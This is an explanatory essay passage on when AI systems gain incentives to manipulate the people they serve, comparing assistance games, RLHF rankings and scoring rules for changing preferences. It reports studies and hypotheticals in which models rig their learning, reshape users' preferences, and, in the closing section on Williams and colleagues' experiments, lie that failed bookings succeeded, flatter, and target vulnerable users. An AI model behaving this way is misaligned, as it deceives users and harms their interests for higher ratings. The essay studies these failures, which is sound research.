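Ward and colleagues apply the test to training on human feedback and find another path, through the person's preferences. She must observe the AI's behaviour to evaluate it, so the behaviour may change what she wants and therefore how she rates it. They add that the incentive exists even in a single-step interaction, though the effect is stronger in longer ones. Holding her preferences fixed removes that path, but the AI can still influence her ratings through what she sees.

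In the assistance game, no arrow leads from the AI's decision to her preferences, so the AI can have no incentive to control them. But her answer does lie on a path:

wording of the question → her answer → the dish the AI cooks → value of the dinner

The test therefore allows an incentive to influence her answer, but the kind of incentive matters. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) separates incentives for direct control from incentives for information. A rating directly affects the score of an AI trained on ratings, so that AI has an incentive to control the rating. In the assistance game, her answer affects the score only through what the AI decides to cook, so the AI has an incentive to get information from it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reaches a corresponding result for systems that use people's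 data to learn a fixed reward function. Under its assumptions, such a system may have an incentive to influence the data only to make it more informative, and a leading question makes it less informative.

### What AssistanceZero tested

Laidlaw and colleagues go further and claim that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward rather than on human feedback. This is true of their Minecraft game. In each episode, the player can see a goal house taken from a dataset, but the assistant can't. Each correct block either of them places or breaks earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, so the assistant can't raise its score by making a half-built house look finished.

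Their training method, AssistanceZero, teaches a neural network to predict both the goal and the player's next action, then uses the predictions to plan ahead. They first compared it with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't plan. The best PPO assistant built 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. Early in training, most of an assistant's guesses are wrong and lose points, so PPO learned to build very little.

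One attempt to help PPO rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw's team warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the player from building in order to place the blocks itself. The safety argument therefore depends on a shared reward as well as a hidden goal.

The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with two methods from the training of language models. The first trains the assistant to predict what players do. The second does the same, then trains it to imitate an expert human assistant. Each assistant worked with the same simulated player.

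| Training method | Share of the house built by the assistant | Blocks the player placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 245 |
| Predicting players | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitating an expert | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

On average, real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert.

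None of these competing methods learned from rankings. Laidlaw and colleagues left out full reinforcement learning from human feedback because it is hard to apply to this game, where a rater would have to say whether a step to the left was better than a step up. The results show that an assistance game can train a useful assistant, but they don't compare how much the two arrangements encourage deception. They also don't measure preference change, because the player's goal stayed the same throughout each episode.

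The claim about deception depends on the scoring rule, which worked here because the computer had the goal stored. There is no such record of what a diner wants. For chat assistants, Laidlaw's team suggest starting from a written description of a task, then having one language model play the user and another judge whether the task was done. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge, though it might learn to fool the judge too.

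### Deciding what her behaviour means

With a real diner, the designers have to specify how her words and actions reveal her values. Armstrong (2020), in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, argues that this is almost the entire problem. The AI can't do much with a probability for each set of values she might have unless it also has what he calls a bridging law, a rule that connects behaviour to preferences. Assistance games usually assume that she knows what she wants and acts on it more or less rationally, and Armstrong thinks both assumptions are false.

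More data about the person won't show which rule is right. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, Rohin Shah agreed that, without further assumptions, someone who pursues one goal perfectly is indistinguishable from someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible.

Manipulation can raise the AI's score if the designers choose a bad rule, such as defining the diner's values as whatever she says they are. Under this rule, the AI still averages 8.25 with a neutral question. With the leading question, every diner counts as a lasagne lover and the AI scores 9.5, although the dinners are worth only 7.6 on average.

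Armstrong calls this rigging the learning process. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a summary of a paper on the problem, he tests for it with a principle called conservation of expected evidence. If the AI gives a 50% chance that she is a pizza lover before it asks, its probabilities after asking must also average 50%. A truthful answer moves the probability to 100% or 0% equally often, so the average stays at 50%. The answer to the leading question, taken at face value, moves it to 0% every time.

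The paper proves that if an AI can rig its learning, there is some way of assigning reward functions to its conclusions that makes it act in a way it predicts will score worse on all of them. For example, the AI can't tell from the diner's choices whether she values the three outcomes at 10, 6 and 0 or at 110, 106 and 100. An AI that accepted whatever numbers she stated would nag her into claiming the larger ones. If the nagging reduced her enjoyment by one point, she would be worse off by either set of numbers, but the AI's score would rise by 99.

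Shah replied that rigging can't be optimal in an assistance game, because the person's values are fixed before the first move and an AI that follows the rules of probability can't expect to push its own beliefs in a chosen direction. He sees the danger in systems where one part estimates the person's preferences by a fixed rule and another part learns to act, since the acting part can learn to distort the estimate. Ranking-based learning is closer to this arrangement because the policy trains against a separate reward model.

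A commenter in an earlier forum exchange, *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, makes a similar argument that covers AIs with a wrong model of people. If the AI knows that its question produced the answer, it won't learn from the answer, and if it doesn't know, it has no reason to choose that question.

But the AI could also know that the wording changes her answer and attribute the change to her values. Armstrong develops this possibility in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. Someone might refuse heroin if asked beforehand, but ask for more after being given some. An AI that assumes people know and report what they want needs one reward function that fits both answers. It might conclude that heroin is good for anyone who gets it before being asked. The best policy would then be forcing heroin on people, and no part of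 the AI would have deceived another.

The same thing could happen when an AI asks a pizza lover what she wants for dinner. She says "pizza" when the question is neutral, but politely agrees when the AI asks, "Shall we have the healthier lasagne?" The AI, which follows Bayes' rule throughout, concludes that she values lasagne at 10 whenever someone proposes it that way. It now expects a value of 9.5 from the leading question and 7 from the neutral one, so it always asks the leading question. She still prefers pizza, and the dinners she gets are worth 5.7 to her.

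Shah accepted much of this. He claimed only that an optimal policy doesn't rig learning relative to the assumptions built into the game, and he denied that writing down an assistance game automatically makes an AI safe. He also agreed that an AI that treated people as rational would probably be unsafe.

The 0.65-point penalty for a leading question protects the diner only if the AI understands why she said yes. This is a serious weakness in assistance games, but it is not a reason to prefer rankings, because the Bradley-Terry formula is also an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and it does not account for how the camera's position affected what the person saw.

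With some reward functions, an AI has a reason to influence the person even if it knows the function exactly. Armstrong points out that a patient may want an operation only if she consents to it. An AI that expects the operation to help her then has a reason to talk her into consenting. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives a cruder example, in which the AI is rewarded for how much its teacher smiles and its best policy may be to drug her.

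### Hiding things for her benefit

An AI that shares the diner's values and understands her behaviour may still gain by controlling what she sees. Emmons and colleagues study assistance games in which each player may see only part of the world. They define an AI as interfering with the person's observations if it could have given her more information without changing anything else.

One reason for an AI to interfere is that it knows something it can't tell the person. In their example, a user picks from a list of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which will work with her other software. The assistant does best by removing the unsuitable ones. A cooking AI might likewise hide recipes whose ingredients have gone off.

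This can be innocent, because the shortened list is more useful to the diner than the full one if she knows what the AI is doing. Emmons and colleagues prove that the players never need to withhold information if we judge withholding by the AI's whole policy and assume that she knows it. They use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because someone who knows the policy may end up more uncertain but can still form accurate beliefs.

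Another reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose the diner uses the Bradley-Terry formula to choose between two options, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. If the AI tells her which is better and by how much, she picks the better one 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, and gets 3.86 on average. If it tells her only which is better, she treats the better option as worth 4, picks it 98.2% of the time, and gets 3.93 on average, so withholding the size of the gap helps her slightly.

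Hiding information also has a drawback, which Emmons and colleagues measured in a simulation with five products. The simulated person could see one of each product's two qualities, and the AI could see the other for some of the products. The AI could hide products from her but could not speak to her. When it had no information that she lacked, each product it hid made the result worse. Hiding some products helped more as the AI's extra information increased. When she chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five, which made the choice for her. The size of these effects in real people depends on how closely they follow the formula used to simulate her choices.

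The case closest to manipulation is when the AI has an incentive to learn her preferences. In another example from the paper, a user has to choose between two computers that are both built for general processing. The assistant makes one look as if it were built for graphics, to learn which kind she prefers before it has to choose for her later. In the kitchen, the AI would offer the diner pizza or lasagne when there are only two lasagnes in the oven. It would be misleading her on purpose, although her later dinners might be better for it. Scoring an AI on true value therefore removes its incentive to make its work look better than it is, but it doesn't remove every incentive to mislead.

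Conversation can remove this reason to interfere too. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both players can message each other freely, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference, even if the person takes what she sees at face value and never uses her choices as signals. The diner can say that she prefers pizza, and the AI can say which ingredients have gone off. The richer interaction makes the AI less likely to mislead her, contrary to Hofstätter's expectation. The proof assumes that sending messages takes no time or effort and that each side understands the other. Real messages take time and people misread them, so Emmons and colleagues expect some interference to remain worthwhile even for an assistant that can talk.

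## Incentives when the AI can change what the person wants

In an assistance game, the AI gains nothing by asking a leading question, because getting a pizza lover to say "lasagne" doesn't make her like lasagne. If a remark can make her like it, this no longer protects her from manipulation.

### An arrow to her preferences

In the causal diagram of the original assistance game, no arrow leads from the AI's decision to her preferences. Hofstätter's follow-up adds that arrow by letting what the AI does affect what she wants next. This creates a new path:

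tonight's remark → what she wants tomorrow → value of tomorrow's dinner

The AI is scored on how much she values the dinner, so it may now have an incentive to change what she wants. The same incentive can arise in any system scored directly on the person's current preferences, which includes an assistance game once those preferences can change.

An AI can score higher by changing what a person wants, without misreading her or lying to her. In the earlier example, an AI that asked neutrally averaged 8.25. If it could turn every pizza lover into a lasagne lover before cooking, it would average 9.5, and the changed diners really would value their dinners that highly.

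A system with a separate reward model can have the opposite incentive. Suppose the AI judges its plans by tonight's reward model, which favours lasagne, and the designers will refit the model next week to the diner's latest choices. If she comes to prefer pizza before then, the AI will start cooking pizza after the refit, which scores lower under tonight's model. The AI therefore has a reason to stop her from changing her mind, perhaps by criticising the pizza her friend makes. The incentive disappears if the AI plans as though the model will never change, but then its plans may go wrong when the model does change.

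### Learning processes that the AI can steer

The theory behind the rigging argument in the last section comes from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines a learning process broadly, as any rule that takes everything the AI has done and seen and gives a probability for each possible reward function. Its main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and then wants whichever career that parent names. The child can get a reward of 10 if they want to be a banker, but only 1 if they want to be a doctor.

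What the child can do by choosing a parent depends on what the parents would say.

| The parents' answers | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, with a 50% chance of each career | None, because the answer is already settled | Uninfluenceable |
| Each has a separate 50% chance of naming either career | The odds stay at 50%, but the choice matters when the parents disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
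| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | The child in effect picks the career | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the AI's actions can change the average of the reward functions it expects to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the outcome depends only on facts about the world, so the AI can learn the answer by asking but can't change it.

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother and gets a reward of 10 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking her, whichever career the child ends up wanting. The child still asks her, for a reward of 9, even though a would-be banker and a would-be doctor would both have been better off without the penalty.

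Keeping the odds fixed doesn't always prevent this kind of behaviour. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can switch its goal to making the other side win. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the AI does best by switching, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

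An AI can also rig the result of a careful procedure. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that has to find out whether people want cake or death from two guards, one of whom always lies. The AI could work out which guard is honest, then ask him and accept his answer. But if it expects an answer that would be hard to act on, it can stop investigating just before it is certain, or force the honest guard to say something else. If it instead asks a random guard at once and believes him, it can't steer the result, but it has an even chance of being wrong. A process that can't be rigged can therefore still be a bad way to find out what people want.

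Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid where the AI must walk to a parent to ask, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary learner, which accepts the first answer it gets, with one whose goal is always what the mother would say.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the comparison learner |
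|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Walks to the mother for an answer it can already predict | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The AI in the second row knows that both parents would say doctor. Until it asks, it gives half weight to the reward for becoming a banker, and half of 10 is more than the full reward of 1 for becoming a doctor. A cooking AI might also avoid asking a question if it could predict an inconvenient answer. The experiment shows that this behavior is mathematically possible, but the grid has only twelve squares and the parents never change their minds, so it doesn't show how likely a large system is to behave this way.

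In the kitchen, an AI that adopts whatever the diner wants at the end of the year has a riggable learning process, even if it always identifies her preferences correctly. If its remarks raise the chance that she comes to prefer lasagne from 10% to 40%, they raise the chance that it adopts lasagne as its goal by the same amount. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while the AI runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for a shared kitchen, which is useful largely because the diner can correct the AI as it works. To make the process uninfluenceable, the designers would have to tie the AI's goal to something it can't affect, such as what the diner wanted before it started.

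### Whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, provide a model in which designers can state this choice exactly. The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state and a single reward function. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, gives the person a cognitive state θ as well, and each θ has its own reward function. The AI's action affects both what happens next and who judges it:

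(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ~ T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Here T gives the probabilities, s is the state of the world and a is the AI's action. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers know all the reward functions and how the AI's actions change a person's reward function from one to another. Nobody knows this about a real person, but they argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because even designers who knew exactly what a person would want in each cognitive state still wouldn't know which state's judgement to use.

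The difficulty arises under normative ambiguity, when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. For example, a diner who prefers pizza may want the AI to keep quiet and cook pizza every night. If the AI's remarks would make her want lasagne every night instead, no policy is best by both her original preference and her new one.

Designers still have to choose between a person's old and new preferences even if they treat her preferences as part of the world, like the temperature of the oven, and write one reward function that covers everything. For example, they have to assign a value to a lasagne that she didn't want yesterday and enjoys today. If they use how much she enjoys it today, they have chosen her new preferences without giving a reason.

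Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, three of which matter most here. Let θ₀ be what the diner wants at the start, θₜ what she wants at dinner t, and θ_H what she wants after the last of H dinners. Each answer is a rule that adds up the rewards for all the dinners, but the rules differ in which preferences determine those rewards.

| Scoring rule | Total score | Argument for the rule |
|---|---|---|
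| Initial preferences | Σ R(dinner t, judged by θ₀) | If later changes don't count, the AI has no reason to cause them |
| Real-time preferences | Σ R(dinner t, judged by θₜ) | She should judge each dinner as the person who eats it |
| Final preferences | Σ R(dinner t, judged by θ_H) | People often judge better in hindsight |

All three arguments sound reasonable, and the rules give the same score when preferences are fixed. Carroll and colleagues show how the scores can differ when preferences change, using the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The designers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up truly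 satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

### One remark under three rules

Letting the AI make a single remark in the kitchen shows how much the rule matters. The diner starts with her usual values, so a pizza dinner is worth 7 to her on average and a lasagne dinner 5.7.

The remark annoys her and takes 1 point off tonight's dinner. After tonight, the remark also changes what she wants, making a good pizza worth 6 to her and a good lasagne 9. The AI succeeds 70% of the time with pizza and 95% with lasagne, so a pizza dinner is then worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 on average, and a lasagne dinner 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. The table gives the AI's best score with and without the remark.

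| Scoring rule | One dinner, silent | One dinner, with the remark | Two dinners, silent | Two dinners, with the remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 7 | 6 | 14 | 13 |
| Real-time preferences | 7 | 6 | 14 | 14.55 |
| Final preferences | 7 | 7.55 | 14 | 16.1 |

If the AI is scored by her initial preferences, it never gains from making the remark. It would keep cooking pizza according to her old values, whatever she came to want, so it would only lose a point.

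Under real-time preferences, making the remark lowers the AI's score over one dinner, because the penalty comes before the diner's preferences change. Over two dinners, the remark raises the score: the AI makes it and cooks a pizza on the first night, which scores 7 − 1 = 6, then cooks a lasagne, which the diner now wants and which scores 8.55.

Under final preferences, a single dinner is enough. The AI makes the remark and cooks lasagne straight away. She didn't want lasagne when she sat down, but the score depends on what she thinks afterwards, so the dinner scores 8.55 − 1 = 7.55. By her original values, it is worth 4.7.

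The AI has the same single remark available under both scoring rules. It makes the remark when scored by the person's final preferences, but when scored by their initial preferences it would stay quiet even if it had a thousand such remarks. The scoring rule can therefore matter more than how much the AI can say.

In the example, the AI gains even though the diner's new favourite dish, lasagne, is worth only 9 to her, while pizza was worth 10 before the remark. It gains because it seldom spoils a lasagne. This is what Hofstätter means by preferences that are easier to satisfy. A more skilful cook would have less reason to change the diner's preferences. If the AI succeeded with pizza 95% of the time, a pizza dinner would be worth 9.5 to her at the start, and the AI would gain nothing from the remark under any of the rules.

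The result for real-time preferences depends on adding points from the diner's earlier self to points from her later one, and we can't tell from her choices whether these points are comparable. If we subtract 2 from every value her later self assigns, so that a good lasagne is worth 7, a good pizza 4 and a failed dish −2, she makes all the same choices. But the second dinner now adds only 6.55 points, and the AI does better by keeping quiet. Whether the AI has an incentive to change her preferences may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice in fitting the reward model.

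Carroll and colleagues consider the reply that Bob, in their conspiracy example, should have given the change a much worse score before it happened. But if the earlier Bob may make his scores more extreme to prevent the change, the later Bob may do the same to secure it, and neither has a reason to stop.

An AI that can't speak can also have these incentives, because it can change what a person likes by getting in her way. Carroll and colleagues give a hypothetical example based on the kitchen game Overcooked, in which a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and the person comes to like whichever she carries more. Suppose she starts out enjoying only plates. If she learned to enjoy onions instead, she would have three enjoyable deliveries per soup rather than one. Under real-time or final preferences, the robot therefore has a reason to block the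 plates until she gives up and carries onions. Under initial preferences, it has a reason to keep her away from the onions, even when carrying one would help, in case she comes to like it.

### Which rule training methods follow

Designers rarely choose between these rules explicitly. They train the AI as though the person had one fixed reward function, and the training method determines when she is consulted. Carroll and colleagues identify the rule that each of several methods most closely matches.

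They liken standard reinforcement learning from human feedback to the rule for final preferences, because people compare outputs after seeing them, when the outputs may already have influenced them. Training may therefore favour anything that gets a rater to pick the current reply, including flattery, sounding authoritative or hiding information. They suggest this as one explanation for why chat assistants tend to tell people what they want to hear.

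Suppose the diner compares a lasagne, with the remark written on the plate in tomato sauce, and a plain pizza. If the remark has changed her preferences by the time she ranks the dinners, she values the lasagne at 9 − 1 = 8 and the pizza at 6. The Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% probability that she picks the lasagne, compared with 1.8% without the remark. The comparison doesn't protect her, because the remark has already changed the preferences she uses to judge both.

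However, many systems learn a reward model first and optimise it later. On one reading, such a model captures what the person wanted when she gave her feedback, and the AI then pursues that for as long as it runs. This is closer to the rule for initial preferences. If the diner changes her mind after the designers have fitted the model, the AI's score stays the same, so the AI gains nothing by influencing her preferences.

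Ranking-based learning can combine the two. Suppose the designers collect rankings of dinners with writing on the plate, fit a reward model to them, and then train the AI without consulting anyone. No diner's preferences change during that training, but the writing had already changed the preferences of people who gave the rankings. The reward model therefore gives high scores to lasagnes with persuasive writing on the plate, and the AI will learn to write on plates. Freezing the reward model after the diner has given her rankings stops the AI from gaining by changing her preferences further, but it doesn't remove the influence already present in her rankings.

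These matches depend on simplifying assumptions, and Carroll and colleagues present them as approximate. The researchers also compare training language models on feedback to a rule that counts only the next step. Recommender systems that learn from clicks match real-time preferences more closely, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

An assistance game could follow any of these rules. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, the computer stores the goal house at the start and scores every block against it, which amounts to using initial preferences. A kitchen assistant that scored each dinner by the diner's current preferences would have a reason to make the remark. Both would be assistance games in the sense that the AI has to infer a hidden reward it shares with a person.

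### Problems with her first preferences

Scoring the AI by the person's initial preferences gave it no incentive to make the remark, but this rule can also keep a person from changing for the better. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot for a man called Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot's designers fit a reward model to his initial preferences and train the chatbot to score well by that model over long conversations. The chatbot would probably encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them by himself.

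The AI may also resist changes in what the person wants. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the designers learn his preferences, the best policy by those initial preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, the AI has an incentive to draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Similarly, if a diner likes only pizza when she first uses the AI, it might never suggest any other food.

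The AI may also have to change a person's preferences to satisfy them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it. An AI that scores his life by his initial preferences will still get him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he would give each later step a score of −10, and it would do the same if he hated it far more.

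Whether the AI has an incentive to influence Derek's preferences depends on the definition. Under the one Everitt and colleagues use, it doesn't, because his new dislike of poetry is a side effect that does not improve its score. Under the broader definition that Carroll and colleagues use, it does, because every best policy changes what he wants. Derek ends up miserable in either case, but the narrower definition is better for finding out whether an AI would look for ways to change someone.

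The commenter found the same weakness in uninfluenceable learning, with the example of the AI that drugs its teacher to make her smile. If the designers fix the goal in advance, the AI can't rig the goal, but changing the person may still be the best way to achieve it.

### How far ahead the AI plans

In the table, the real-time row changes sign when the number of dinners goes from one to two. An AI's planning horizon is the number of future steps that count in its score. Researchers have disagreed about whether a longer horizon makes influence more likely, and Carroll and colleagues reconcile their views by separating three effects.

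- **More becomes possible.** If it takes twenty dinners to change what someone wants, an AI that trains on single dinners can't discover how to do it.
- **More becomes worthwhile.** Influence often costs something at first and pays later. Turning Bob into a believer costs 100 points in the first step and earns 100 in each one after that, so it becomes the best policy only when at least three steps count.
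- **Long-term costs become visible.** Some influence pays at once and does harm later, and only an AI with a long enough horizon takes the harm into account.

The second effect is large in the kitchen example. Each dinner after the remark is worth 1.55 points more to the changed diner than a pizza dinner was to the original one, so under real-time preferences the AI gains 1.55 × (H − 1) − 1 points over H dinners. Over a year of dinners, the AI would still gain even if making the remark lost it more than 500 points instead of 1. A remark that worked only 10% of the time would be worth making if at least eight dinners counted and the AI could see whether it had worked.

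Assistance games often use a discount factor γ instead of a fixed number of steps, so that tomorrow's dinner counts γ times as much as tonight's. The remark then increases the total discounted reward whenever γ is above about 0.39. Designers who want an assistant to take next week into account would normally set γ far higher.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple class of problems. The person has two possible reward functions, nothing is random, and one action by the AI permanently changes her from the first to the second. Suppose the AI can achieve a higher long-run average reward by her new preferences than it could by her old ones without changing her. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that is best by real-time preferences changes her. However much reward the AI loses by making the change, it loses it only once and benefits at every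 later step.

But the theorem applies only when the average is higher in the long run, and with clickbait it isn't. A misleading headline gets a click today, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will show it. But users who click on a lot of clickbait stop trusting the recommendations and enjoy them less, so a system with a longer horizon does better by showing them proper news. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

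The same longer horizon could let a recommender learn how to make people addicted to it, something no system could learn from a single click. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical and say it is an open question whether real recommenders find such strategies.

As the horizon grows, influencing the person can become the best policy and then stop being the best. In an example from the paper's appendix, the AI can leave the person alone and earn 1 point per step. If it influences her, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as the benefit wears off. Influencing her is the best policy when the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps, and leaving her alone is best when it is shorter or longer. A designer who tested the system only at 5 and 20 steps would therefore miss the incentive to influence her.

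The horizon also complicates the comparison between the two kitchens. A system that learns from rankings of single dinners may have a horizon of one dinner, while an assistant that cooks with someone for years would ideally plan for all of those dinners. If both used real-time preferences, the assistant would have the stronger incentive to make the remark, but because of its longer horizon rather than its conversations. Under final preferences, the ranking system has an incentive to make the remark even with a horizon of one dinner.

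### Guarantees when preferences respond to the past

Changing preferences also limit what anyone can prove about assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient learning methods for a person and an assistant who play the same game over many rounds. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and both get the same reward, between 0 and 1.

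The paper measures their success against the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. Its methods guarantee a 1 − 1/e share (about 63%) of that pair's score, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the game goes on. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share.

The guarantee holds only if the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. Preferences can still vary over time, as when a diner wants soup in winter and salad in summer, but the condition fails if the diner wants lasagne because of something the AI said last week.

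The paper considers what happens without the condition if an adversary who knows everything about the earlier rounds picks each new preference to make the pair fail. Suppose there are three dishes, and the assistant earns 1 point for making the one the diner wants. She can communicate only by putting out a fork or a spoon. For the pair to have more than a 50% chance of getting a dish right, one of these signals must lead the assistant to make that dish more than half the time. Each signal can do this for only one dish, so at least one dish has no such signal, and the adversary makes her want that dish. The pair can therefore expect at most half a point per round.

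With hindsight, they could have done better. The rarest of the three dishes came up in at most a third of the rounds, so a fixed code for the other two would have earned at least two thirds of a point per round. The pair falls short by at least one sixth of a point per round, however long they play. More generally, if the person has M possible actions, where M is at least 2 but smaller than the number of preferences, there are games in which every learning method has an expected total shortfall over T rounds of at least

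(M − 1) / (2M + 2) × T

The theorem shows only that some games are this hard, and its proof uses games in which the person has too few actions to signal every preference. It doesn't cover a diner who can name the dish she wants. The shortfall is also measured from the full hindsight score, not from 63% of it. In the game with three dishes, 63% of two thirds is about 0.42, which is less than half a point, so that game doesn't rule out the weaker guarantee of 63%. The same argument with five dishes and four signals narrowly rules it out.

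In the theorem, an adversary controls the preferences and works against both the person and the assistant. The theorem is also not about manipulation, which occurs in Hofstätter's case because the assistant changes the preferences to raise its own score. A diner who slowly comes to like what she often eats is much more predictable than an adversary, so an assistant might learn to serve her well.

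But even an assistant that did well by this measure might have manipulated the diner, because the measure compares policies on the preferences that actually occurred. If an early remark turns her into a lasagne lover, the measure compares the assistant's later dinners with the best dinners for a lasagne lover, not with the pizzas she would otherwise have wanted.

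## Chat systems that combine conversation with ratings

A chat assistant talks with people, like the AI in the shared kitchen, but its developers often train it on ratings, like the AI in the ranking kitchen. The episode is a conversation or one reply within it. The AI can make remarks and ask questions, and it gains whenever its remarks or questions lead to a better rating. The person giving the rating may be the one it has been talking to.

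### Who gives the rating

An outside rater reads a transcript of a conversation in which the AI addressed its remarks to somebody else. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the AI usually knows nothing about this rater, so it can raise its score only with tactics that work on average across all raters.

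A paid rater may instead hold the conversation herself and score the replies as she goes. Her messages give the AI information about her, so it can adapt to her. Williams and colleagues consider this closer to the situation of an ordinary user who clicks a thumbs-up button. But an ordinary user brings her own problem and follows no rating guidelines, and the AI may remember her from earlier chats.

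Knowing the rater can make flattery worthwhile for an AI. Suppose that praising a diner's taste raises the rating by 3 points for 2% of diners and lowers it by 1 point for everyone else. An AI that can't tell the diners apart would lose 0.92 points per diner on average by flattering them all, so it does better to flatter no one. If it can recognise the 2%, it can flatter only them and gain 3 points from each. Even when it is unsure about a diner, flattery raises the expected rating if it has more than a 25% chance of working.

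Some methods infer ratings from users' replies, without needing a click. *WildReward* (2026) turns a user's next message into a score from 1 to 5 and trains a reward model on the scores. "Okay, next question" normally counts as neutral, while an enthusiastic follow-up question gets a 4. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes another way to train on users' replies. Its experiments used a fixed set of conversations, but the paper recommends that a deployed model keep learning from the people it talks to. The diner's answer to a remark about lasagne would then also be her rating of the remark. If the remark had already changed what she wants, the rating would reflect her new preferences, as under the rule for final preferences.

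### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns from the approval of the people it talks to. They used simulated users for ethical and practical reasons. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model that is now several generations old, and trained it in four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
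|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Asks for a booking, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
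| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round, a second language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Unlike the Bradley-Terry method, it doesn't need two replies to the same message. The researchers repeated the rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

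Before training, the model rarely did anything harmful, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was considering stealing medication from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her on how to hide the theft. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same kind of training.

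Some of the settings made this outcome likely. The booking tool always failed, and users who tried the risky activity had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and they don't claim to know how often it would happen with real users.

They call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because the model exploits flaws in how users give ratings rather than changing users in deep or lasting ways. The therapy users already wanted encouragement, and the booking users only had a false belief. Action advice comes closest to a preference shift, since the user begins unsure and ends up pleased to have tried the activity. But the researchers wrote that pleasure into the simulation, so it can't show whether a real person's preferences would change.

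### Targeting a small minority

Few real users would reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Some gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and their background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The rest rewarded good advice, and their notes described them as independent.

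Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give them such replies while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. It also learned to target users who weren't described as gullible. When the groups differed only in their favourite colour, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red but not in those who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because safety training had made it more careful with people described as gullible.

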